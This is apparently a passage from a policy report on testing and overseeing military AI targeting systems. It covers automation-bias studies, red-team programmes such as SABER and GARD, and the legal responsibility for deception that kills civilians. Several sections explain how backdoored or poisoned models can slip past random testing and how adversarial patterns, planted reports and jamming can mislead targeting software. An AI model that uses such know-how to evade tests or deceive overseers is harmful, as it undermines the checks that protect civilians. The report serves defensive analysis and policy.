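| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets did better even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

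These rates probably understate the danger, because the number of trials suggests that they include cases where people had already given the same wrong answer and so couldn't be misled. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, cadets who were right at first switched after wrong advice about 11 per cent of the time (8.3 / 0.77), and members of the public about 35 per cent of the time (18.2 / 0.52). These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

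The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. However, it counts as averse everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner is better evidence that aversion can kill. The American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down the plane with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that result.

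Wrong advice was easier to reject in the aircraft test than it would be in a targeting room. Participants chose an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the box and the picture together. The advice was also wrong half the time. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Attackers may therefore gain the most from deceiving a system that has been right for months.

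The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Relying more on a tested system is normally reasonable, but a backdoored model can also pass extensive testing, so an adversary could exploit that reliance.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested soldiers in conditions closer to real targeting. It recreated the interface of a military decision-support system for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of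 automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A reviewer who trusts software less than a colleague may reject real targets and still approve a convincing fake. The difference in trust also disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract presents this as a benefit, because explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But details planted by an adversary could remove a reviewer's caution just when it was needed.

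Research outside the military also gives some reason to trust professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

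Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that trained officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence about how officers would handle errors that an adversary has designed to look convincing, because the wrong advice in the aircraft tests came at random.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza and speed over Iran

The best-known figure for review time comes from Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identifies suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target. A reader on Schneier on Security quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that repeats the figure and says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign.

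Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, say the early reports that reviews took only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving reviewers more time would not have been enough, because the rules would still have allowed strikes on weak evidence.

Hurrying is tempting because 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty seconds might be enough to see that an object labelled "rifle" is a turtle, since the cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, but it isn't enough to find out where a report came from.

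The public claims about AI in the US campaign against Iran concern the speed of the whole process. Cooper, writing under his own name in the same post, said AI could turn work that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", but he didn't say how long anyone spent checking a target. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also rely partly on media reports to describe Maven's role in the campaign's pace.

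The number of strikes isn't enough to calculate the review time either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel could have spent nearly half an hour on each one. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

### When review helps

A reviewer needs evidence that the same deception hasn't affected. The deployer could show the image first and reveal the software's label only after the reviewer has recorded an answer, as in the aircraft experiments. For a nomination based on reports, the reviewer needs the original sources and a way to request new evidence, such as a drone flight or a call to someone who knows the town. The screen should also show when each sensor last observed the place and which buildings the system left out of its estimate, because otherwise the reviewer can check only what the software included.

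The time available for review has to grow with the target list. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, so giving each target the same attention would require about 180 times as much reviewing. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany discuss allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, which would shorten the list. Shereshevsky warns that such limits would work only if they didn't encourage defenders to move more of their forces in among civilians. A deployer could also make nominations lapse if nobody finishes checking them in time.

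Reviewers need practice with outputs from a deceived system, because real ones may be too rare to learn from. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to an ordinary suitcase to keep screeners alert. An army could add known false nominations to the daily list, with a software block to stop them from reaching a weapon, and then tell reviewers which ones they missed. These should include nominations based on planted reports as well as disguised vehicles. The army could also use the results to estimate how often its reviewers reject false nominations.

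Finally, a reviewer must have the authority to stop a strike. In 2003, errors by the automated systems of US Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established organisational practice of defaulting to automatic settings. War on the Rocks likewise argues that doctrine, command climate and how superiors evaluate officers determine whether they treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. Analysts have a reason to approve nominated targets if their superiors count approvals. A rejection should therefore stand until new evidence arrives, and the analyst shouldn't have to prove that the target is civilian.

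Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer had any of this. Amoroso and colleagues support a "glass box" rule, under which weapons would automatically record how their operators took part in each engagement. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, proposed the rule. If armies also applied it to decision-support systems, the record could include what was on the screen, how long the reviewer looked at it and whether anyone overruled a rejection.

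## How are these systems tested against a deliberate adversary?

Armed forces test most equipment by trying it many times in typical conditions and counting the failures. This works for a lorry's brakes but less well for targeting software, because an adversary may alter the scene to make the software fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers show a model 3,000 randomly chosen street scenes with no military objects in them, and it never marks a target. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce one 5 per cent of the time is given by

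(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model marks a false target in no more than about one scene in 1,000, but only for scenes like those in the test. If one arrangement of objects in 1,000 fools the model, an adversary who discovers it can set it up in every street, and the model will then fail almost every time.

Random testing is weaker still against a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one scene in a million, the chance that a test of 10,000 scenes includes it is

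1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

A test would need about 3 million scenes for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared, testers might overlook the failure it caused. A model that fails in one ordinary scene in 1,000 would make about ten ordinary mistakes in a test of 10,000 scenes, and the planted mistake would look like another of these.

A red team searches for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the standard American definition, a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks so that the defenders can improve their security. The value of a clean result then depends on how good the team is. Suppose half of all models of a certain kind have a serious weakness, and a red team finds it 70 per cent of the time when it exists. If the team finds nothing, the chance that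 the model has the weakness anyway is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

A claim that a system "passed red-teaming" means little without details of how long the team had, what access it had and which attacks it tried.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams look for flaws in a single model and neglect how it interacts with its users and surroundings. They propose testing both the model itself and the whole system throughout its development and use. When testing a targeting system, a team that examined only Maven's image models would miss a planted social media post, an out-of-date database entry and a reviewer who trusts both.

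Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue that existing cyber red teams should take on this work, because those teams already have formal rules of engagement and experience imitating realistic adversaries. Their paper, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also points out that AI systems often contain bugs nobody can patch. A software company usually fixes an ordinary bug before announcing it. An army can retrain a model to resist one pattern, but the general weakness remains, so the army has to decide who should know about a flaw it can't fix.

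A red team also needs a list of attacks to try. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For models that classify or predict, the main groups are adversarial inputs, poisoning, and attacks that extract private data or the model itself. For models that generate text and pictures, NIST adds prompt injection and misuse.

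The taxonomy helps testers notice what they have left out, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It also focuses on attacks against the AI. A team that used it as its only checklist might test a language model for hidden instructions but not test what happens when a ferry broadcasts the identity of a supply ship.

DARPA's first big programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was announced in 2019 and dealt mostly with defences. At the time, people who developed a defence usually chose which attacks to test it against. GARD's researchers built shared tools to make that harder. A test platform called Armory ran the same attacks on any defence, and the research organisation MITRE collected more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. DARPA made these tools public in 2021, and the programme later passed its results to the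 Pentagon's chief digital and AI office.

GARD made it easier to compare defences. But most of its tests used stored or simulated data, so they couldn't show whether an attack would work on a real vehicle with several sensors and a driver trying to recover. IARPA's TrojAI had the same limitation because it tested finished models on isolated computers.

### SABER takes the attacks outdoors

SABER, the DARPA programme that followed, is meant to fill this gap. Bastian (2025), the army officer who runs it, told potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks in the way a real adversary might. His slides mark eight places where an adversary could interfere, from the landscape photographed for training data to the data feed of a deployed model.

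One example in the slides combines two attacks. Electronic interference first cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and the drone's own AI takes over. The red team then redirects the drone with false sensor data. Either attack alone might do little harm, but together they misdirect the drone and remove the person who might have recognised the mistake. A drone that is safe because a human approves its strikes may therefore stop being safe under jamming.

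SABER has two exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a small helicopter-type drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment takes at least seven days, and the red team must consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA will vary how much the red team knows, from full access to the model to almost none, and will also test poisoned data. It plans to measure effects on both the machine and a human supervisor's decisions.

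DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 8 km/h under attack, so P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is about 2.2. An attack with the same T and C that slowed the vehicle to 4 km/h would raise R to about 2.9, an improvement of 29 per cent. DARPA wants an improvement of at least 20 per cent by the third experiment.

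This score is a poor measure of danger to civilians. An attack that sent the vehicle through a crowded market at full speed would leave P at 1, as if nothing had gone wrong. The slides for the drone exercise list mission success and failure as the measures. A strike drone that hits a school and one that comes down in an empty field would both count as failures. The testers could fix this by putting dummy civilians and protected buildings on the range and counting how many the system endangers.

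The slides also list the drone's failure rate as its performance under attack. DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack, because using the failure rate in the formula would give a more damaging attack a lower score.

SABER leaves out much of what the US military already uses to find targets. It excludes large language models, and it tests vehicles and drones that might enter service within one to three years, not the decision-support systems that propose targets now. A finding about a drone's camera might apply to Maven's image models, but the programme wouldn't show whether a planted report can put a warehouse on Maven's target list, or whether anyone would remove it.

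DARPA also says it is not interested in defence, although the red team will share its findings with the owners of the systems it attacks. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency are partners in the programme. The practical benefit will depend on whether they act on the findings.

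The contracts came about a year after DARPA asked for proposals. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The programme's plan allows four months of preparation, nine months for each exercise and two months to finish. If the work started in February, the ground-vehicle exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around December 2027. No results appear to be public yet.

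### Who can refuse to field a system

A red team can find a weakness without having any power to keep the system out of service. The main rules differ in what they cover and in who has that power:

| Rule or body | What it covers | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Senior officials, but the deputy defence secretary can waive their review in an urgent military need |
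| US operational test office | Mainly large procurement programmes | Not the office itself, which approves test plans and reports to Congress |
| UK Ministry of Defence rules, JSP 936 | Military AI of all kinds | Senior officials who must accept or reject the risk |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | The state that wants to use them |

Directive 3000.09 has the clearest requirement to test against an adversary. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. It also requires new tests after software changes.

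Two years later, the Pentagon still lacked much of what it needed to meet this requirement. According to Bastian's slides, no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and there was no test ground for combined attacks. Cyber testing has six established phases, ending with a full attack by people imitating an adversary. For AI, the slides show only three early phases, which are setting the security requirements, working out where an adversary could attack, and looking for isolated weaknesses. Bastian had reason to stress the gaps because he was making the case for his own programme, but he was unusually frank about systems that the Pentagon was already buying.

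The Pentagon has also weakened its independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from more than 90 staff to 46. Congress responded later that year with a partial safeguard in Section 1507 of the yearly defence policy law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the section bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification. The section doesn't give those teams more people or any experience with AI.

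### New laws on AI security

The same law, which took effect in December 2025, was the first to require a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write one. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, lists the threats the policy must address, including tampering with models, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and the department must train its staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI. Congress was due to receive a review of existing practices by 31 August 2026. The review is meant to identify gaps, including the risks from unauthorised AI software that staff already use.

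Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the Pentagon's AI contractors. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that the framework must cover poisoned data, adversarial tampering and insider threats. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for such rules, says it also covers the supply chain and incident reporting. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the Pentagon must write the framework into its procurement rules and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Suppliers could then lose business for failing to meet it, which would give them a stronger incentive to comply than a voluntary checklist would.

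That incentive may be delayed. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification scheme, which it had planned to begin on 10 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension delays part of the process for enforcing Section 1513 but doesn't repeal the section itself.

Section 1533 goes beyond computer security by creating a team to write a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for their performance, testing procedures and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Lawfare doubts that the Pentagon will apply the section with as much concern for safety as its text suggests, because the department's leaders have emphasized speed so heavily. It expects more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity. If that is right, the Pentagon may test more carefully for stolen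 models and altered parameters than for the errors that put civilians on a target list.

The House's draft of the next law, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would go further. It would have the Pentagon update its policy on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, including by changing Directive 3000.09. The new rules would cover approval, testing, human involvement and quick retesting. This would address Rosen and Anderson-Samways's complaint that the directive leaves out decision-support systems.

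The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to open debate failed. The two chambers would still have to agree on a common text, so the AI provisions could change or disappear.

### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons, and they require the ministry's organisations to name senior people who answer for AI risks throughout a system's life. This avoids the gap in the American directive. But JSP 936 mainly covers who must assess and accept a risk, and it doesn't set a maximum failure rate for targeting systems under red-team attack.

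NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including a commitment to test the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life. Its 2024 strategy calls for a shared system of testing across the alliance. Each member still tests and approves its own weapons, so these commitments depend on national governments. They became more pressing in 2025, when NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters. If several countries feed data into one system, a weakness in one country's source could mislead the others, and no single country's test would cover the whole system.

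### Legal reviews before a weapon enters service

The oldest of these checks is the legal review required by Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and most other NATO members have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy, and the waiver in Directive 3000.09 doesn't remove the need for a legal review.

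A reviewer has to decide, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For a bomb, accuracy tests largely answer this. For a weapon guided by a trained model, the reviewer also needs to know how the model behaves when someone tries to deceive it. A model that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered pictures might pass easily, but it might look indiscriminate if a cheap printed panel made it fire on buses.

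It is less clear how far the law requires a reviewer to consider such attacks. The Red Cross commentary on Article 36 says that a state need not foresee every way in which someone could misuse a weapon. This limit concerns a deployer who misuses its own weapon, so it does not exclude enemy deception from the review. Enemies have always used camouflage and decoys, so their countermeasures are part of the normal circumstances in which a weapon operates. A review that assumed a passive adversary would leave those circumstances out.

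A second difficulty is that lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems count as a means or method of warfare. A state could therefore treat target-ranking software as an office tool and never review it. That would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 36 if the software in practice determines which buildings a commander considers bombing.

Each state also conducts its own reviews and rarely publishes them. Opinio Juris argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies' assurances. It says states should show, in a way others can verify, that their use of these tools is lawful, and companies should give them the information they need. Article 36 doesn't require this, so states would have to reach a new agreement or publish voluntarily.

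### Would the software recognise a red cross?

Most of these tests measure whether a system does its military job, but Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes testing whether it avoids attacking protected people. The Pentagon's operational test office would show targeting software scenes containing protective emblems, such as the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, and fail the software if it recommended a strike.

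According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It also says that humanitarian emblems seem to be missing from military training data or treated as background, though this is an inference because outsiders can't inspect the data. A model trained mainly on combat could mistake aid workers for soldiers because both travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use a lot of radio equipment and store supplies in guarded compounds.

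A pass-or-fail test needs a stated number of trials. If the software leaves alone all the emblems in 60 scenes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The test should also include targets that the software ought to find, because otherwise a system that never recommends anything would pass.

An army wouldn't learn much about how emblem-recognition software performs against a deliberate adversary by testing it on clean, well-lit pictures. A red team should also try to make the software overlook a real emblem, and the test should include faded paint, snow, night cameras and steep viewing angles. The testers should report the height above which the sensor can't resolve the emblem. Above that height, the software would need another source, such as an up-to-date list of hospitals.

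An adversary could also do the opposite and put a red cross on a missile launcher. Just Security accepts that an adversary might misuse emblems or poison training data to cause an outrage, but argues that an enemy's crime doesn't cancel the duty to protect civilians. The test would only stop the software from recommending a strike. A commander with good evidence that the ambulance is really a launcher could still examine the case under the law.

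*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a different remedy, a new emblem that sensors could detect at several frequencies. This might protect a hospital when the operator is too far away to see its roof. The emblem's designers recognise that people could misuse it, and they consider how to control its distribution. Just Security thinks such proposals face high technical hurdles, and it would start with the existing emblems. A new emblem would also take years to reach small clinics, and until then software might treat a building without one as less likely to be protected.

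Many civilians have no emblem. Aid organisations often use their own logos, and Just Security recommends that software recognise these too. It also suggests that the International Committee of the Red Cross set up a working group on training data and standards, perhaps with the UN's humanitarian office. A school or a bus usually carries neither an emblem nor a logo, so the test would probably not have protected the children in Minab.

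Just Security therefore also recommends that commanders certify, before using a system, that testers have checked it against local humanitarian groups and civilian life. It compares the 2021 drone strike in Kabul with an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. In both cases, someone had been seen loading a car with what turned out to be water containers. A model trained on car bombs from an earlier war might flag that as suspicious anywhere. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how either target was chosen, so these cases illustrate the risk but don't show that an algorithm was responsible.

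### Retesting and telling people what went wrong

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested, as the change between versions of Claude in the Vals tests showed. When a developer changes the model, the earlier 3,000 trials no longer give an upper bound on its failure rate, and even a small update may remove a defence against a known attack.

The simplest precaution is to keep every attack that has worked and run it again on each new version. This takes little work, but it tests only for old weaknesses, and developers may end up training the model to pass the test. A red team therefore has to add new attacks, and the testers should keep some of them secret from the developer. They should also retest when the army moves the system to another region or adds a data source, because either change can expose the same model to a new kind of deception.

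The House bill would give retesting some legal force. Under its Section 1501, anyone in the Pentagon who discovered a serious AI incident or weakness would have to report it to a designated official. Weaknesses that affect the whole department would require a written correction plan, and someone would have to confirm that the fix was in place before the system could stay in operational use. Contractors and soldiers who reported a problem in good faith would be protected from retaliation. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and model data, which investigators of the incidents described earlier often lacked.

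The bill's definition of an incident includes near misses that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The Chinese ship's false cargo report would probably qualify if it came from a Pentagon chatbot. But the public would learn little about any single case. Congress would receive a yearly report with the number of incidents and the main trends. The report would be mostly unclassified but could include a secret annex.

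Just Security goes further and wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose whether an algorithm played a part in an incident that harmed civilians, and which algorithm, even if it only supported a human decision. The department would then have to keep the necessary records, and could no longer say that it couldn't tell whether AI was involved, as it reportedly did about the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

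A separate Lawfare article on the Minab strike objects to concentrating on the technology and says the real problem is a badly flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it. That is a good reason to test the process as well. During an exercise, testers could plant an old military classification on a building that is now a school and see whether the software, the analyst or the legal adviser notices, because a good score for the image model matters little if none of them does.

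### Cost, secrecy and speed

Realistic tests are slow. If one outdoor trial takes 20 minutes, 3,000 trials take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks around the clock. An army can't repeat that for every update, but it can replay thousands of stored scenes on a computer and run far fewer outdoor trials to check the computer's results. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) allows for such compromises because it directs the Pentagon to weigh the cost of security requirements against their benefits. This weighing could undervalue the benefits, because the costs appear in a contractor's budget while much of the benefit goes to people in another country who have no say in the decision.

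The two announced SABER contracts are also small by military standards, totaling $7.9 million. The Pentagon said that shrinking its operational test office would save more than $300 million a year.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a published list of patterns that fool a fielded model would help an adversary, and retraining may not remove the underlying weakness. SABER's exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything its researchers want to publish. These restrictions are reasonable for the details of an attack but harder to justify for everything else. A government could publish who ran the tests, the number of trials, the broad types of attack and whether the system passed the emblem test, without revealing how to defeat it. Cleared inspectors from outside the programme could check the rest.

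Too much secrecy can also hide a weakness from the deployer's own analysts and from allies who share the system. If only the red team and the manufacturer know that a model performs badly against decoys, an analyst using it will trust it more than they do.

Commanders also worry that testing will slow them down. During an exercise in Morocco in 2026, a US officer told CBS News that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier (*AI warfare is here*, 2026). Testing a system before fielding it delays the arrival of the next version but doesn't slow a decision like that one. In January 2026 Hegseth set a goal of making new commercial models available to the department within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for a red team to plan an attack, carry it out and repeat it after a repair.

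The House bill has one section on deploying models rapidly and another on revalidating them rapidly. These aims could be compatible if the amount of testing depended on the use. A model that summarises supply records might need only an automatic overnight check. A model that helps to choose targets could wait for red-team testing while the army kept using the version that had already passed. An army that is losing soldiers because the old version fails to detect launchers would have a stronger case for hurrying, but it could still limit the new version to places with few civilians until the tests were finished.

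## Who is legally responsible when one side deceives the other's system and civilians die?

The law of war allows armies to deceive each other. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, provided they break no other rule of the law of war. An expert manual on air and missile warfare gives "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" as examples, and Kwik thinks this phrase describes adversarial inputs very well. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

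Normally, the side that fires has an attacker's legal duties even if its enemy has deceived it. A bomb that misses because of a deception is still part of an attack by the side that dropped it, and that side has to allow for the tricks it can foresee. If an adversary's banner causes a drone to fire on a block of flats, the side that deployed the drone is usually considered to have attacked the flats.

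That answer seems less fair when nobody could have noticed the trick. Kwik imagines a tank crew that obeys a radio order to attack its own side and kills a fellow soldier and several people at a market. Most people would blame the crew for its stupidity, but it is harder to blame a drone's operators when a pattern that means nothing to a human eye fools the drone. Kwik worries most that each side will regard the other as the attacker, so that neither takes the precautions that protect civilians.

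### What changes if the adversary is the attacker

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence, but a sticker or an altered training picture is harmless in itself. Lawyers had the same difficulty with cyber operations, and many now judge an operation by the violence it causes. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert study of the law on cyber warfare, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. By the same reasoning, using an adversarial pattern can be an attack.

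An attacker has the full duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. If the attacker uses a backdoor, precaution could mean triggering it only when few civilians are nearby. An adversary that doesn't legally count as an attacker has lighter duties. It must still take constant care to spare civilians, so Kwik thinks it may not use a deception that will obviously make a weapon attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street. But it doesn't have to weigh the likely civilian deaths against its own military gain.

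### Three tests for shifting responsibility

The Oslo Manual is a non-binding set of rules that a group of international experts published in 2020. Under its Rule 45, anyone who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long.

An adversarial input rarely gives full control, so the manual's commentary on partial interference matters more. By Kwik's account, it distinguishes three situations:

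- The adversary knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of targets, of its choice. Responsibility shifts to the adversary.
- The adversary intends the weapon to hit civilians or to fire indiscriminately. Responsibility again shifts to the adversary.
- The adversary can foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate but doesn't intend it. The deployer keeps the attacker's duties, although the adversary may have broken its own duty of constant care.

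If the two sides are still struggling for control of the weapon, the experts accept that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible.

William Boothby, a British military lawyer, adds the idea of a "parry", in which a defender turns violence away from the intended target without trying to use the weapon for itself, for example by throwing an incoming missile off course. Boothby doesn't think such a defender takes on an attacker's duties, but the position changes if the defender can effectively decide what the weapon will hit.

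Kwik argues instead that an adversary is carrying out an attack if it could foresee that its deception would kill, injure or destroy, whether or not it wanted the violence. He objects that under the Oslo Manual, the same wild shooting can count as an attack or not, depending on whether the adversary intended it or only expected it. He finds that distinction, though common in criminal law, a peculiar way to decide who has to protect civilians. He also points out that even a careful deployer often can't detect these patterns in advance, which leaves the adversary as the only side able to take precautions.

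A backdoor is the deception most likely to count as an attack under Kwik's test, because the adversary chooses when and where to set it off. Poisoning that makes a model generally less reliable is less likely to count, since the adversary may not know where the deployer will use the model. Hiding soldiers from a weapon is hard to call an attack, because it usually makes the weapon fire less. Some lawyers might still call it one if the deception seriously damaged the deployer's military capacity.

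### A pattern at the market

Suppose an autonomous drone guards a town, and an adversary has designed a pattern that makes its software mark anyone carrying it as armed. Shoppers at the market are carrying bags with the pattern, and the drone kills several of them. The table shows who would have an attacker's duties under each test, in three versions of the story:

| What the adversary did | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
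|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the bags to shoppers so that the drone would shoot them | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Spread patterned cloth around the town to draw fire away from its soldiers, and could foresee that shoppers would die | Adversary if it intended indiscriminate fire, deployer if it only foresaw it | Probably the deployer, because this is a parry | Adversary |
| Laid patterned sheets over empty trenches outside the town, and a trader unexpectedly stole one and made bags from it | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

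Under all three tests, an adversary that wants the shoppers dead has directed an attack at civilians, which may be a war crime. The choice of test also makes no difference in the case of the stolen sheet, because the adversary neither wanted nor expected the deaths.

Boothby's and Kwik's approaches differ when the adversary only wants the drone to waste its ammunition. Under Boothby's, the adversary could spread the cloth without first asking whether the expected deaths would be excessive, though it would still have to take constant care to spare civilians. Under Kwik's, it would have to treat the drone's shooting as its own attack. That attack could hardly be lawful in a busy town, because the drone might fire at almost anyone. Using the same cloth in an open field with no civilians might raise no legal problem.

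Kwik's test seems better in the shoppers' case, but it is awkward for defenders who redirect a weapon to save lives. When Britain misled Germany about where the V-1s were landing, officials could foresee deaths in the suburbs where the bombs would fall instead. Because of those deaths, the deception might count as an attack under Kwik's test, even if fewer people died overall. It would be strange to say Britain attacked its own suburbs, and Boothby's parry avoids that result. A test based on foreseeable harm probably needs an exception for defenders who reasonably expect to reduce total civilian harm.

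An adversary can also mislead a decision-support system without interfering with any weapon. If it plants a report that a school is a barracks and an officer approves the strike, Rule 45 fits badly because nobody has taken control of the aircraft. Under the ordinary rule on ruses, the officer's side is the attacker. Yet the adversary chose the building, so it may have more control over who dies than it would by using patterned cloth. Kwik's reasoning could cover this case, because his examples include false intelligence and deceived human operators. An adversary that deliberately named the school would also have broken the rule of distinction, regardless of the deployer's remaining duties.

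### What the deployer still owes

Even if the adversary counts as the attacker, the deployer still has to monitor its systems, make them resistant to deception, and step in when they unexpectedly endanger civilians. In the market case, the operators would have to stop the drone as soon as they saw it shooting at shoppers, if they could.

An adversary's crime doesn't release the deployer of an AI system from its own legal responsibilities. If fighters hide behind civilians, the other side still may not carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the fighters for the deaths. Kwik applies the same principle to a deployer whose enemy has used an unlawful deception.

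He holds the deployer responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify. The deployer would have a weak defence if the developer had trained its model on public pictures without checking them and some turned out to be poisoned. Its defence would be much stronger if the developer had checked its data carefully and missed a sophisticated backdoor. A commander may normally trust that a weapon has passed its legal review, but not after seeing signs in the field that someone has tampered with it.

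Researchers have published adversarial patterns that work on real objects since at least 2017, so a deployer can hardly claim that this kind of deception is unforeseeable. The deployer may still be unable to recognise a particular pattern before the first strike, but that would be a much less convincing excuse for later strikes.

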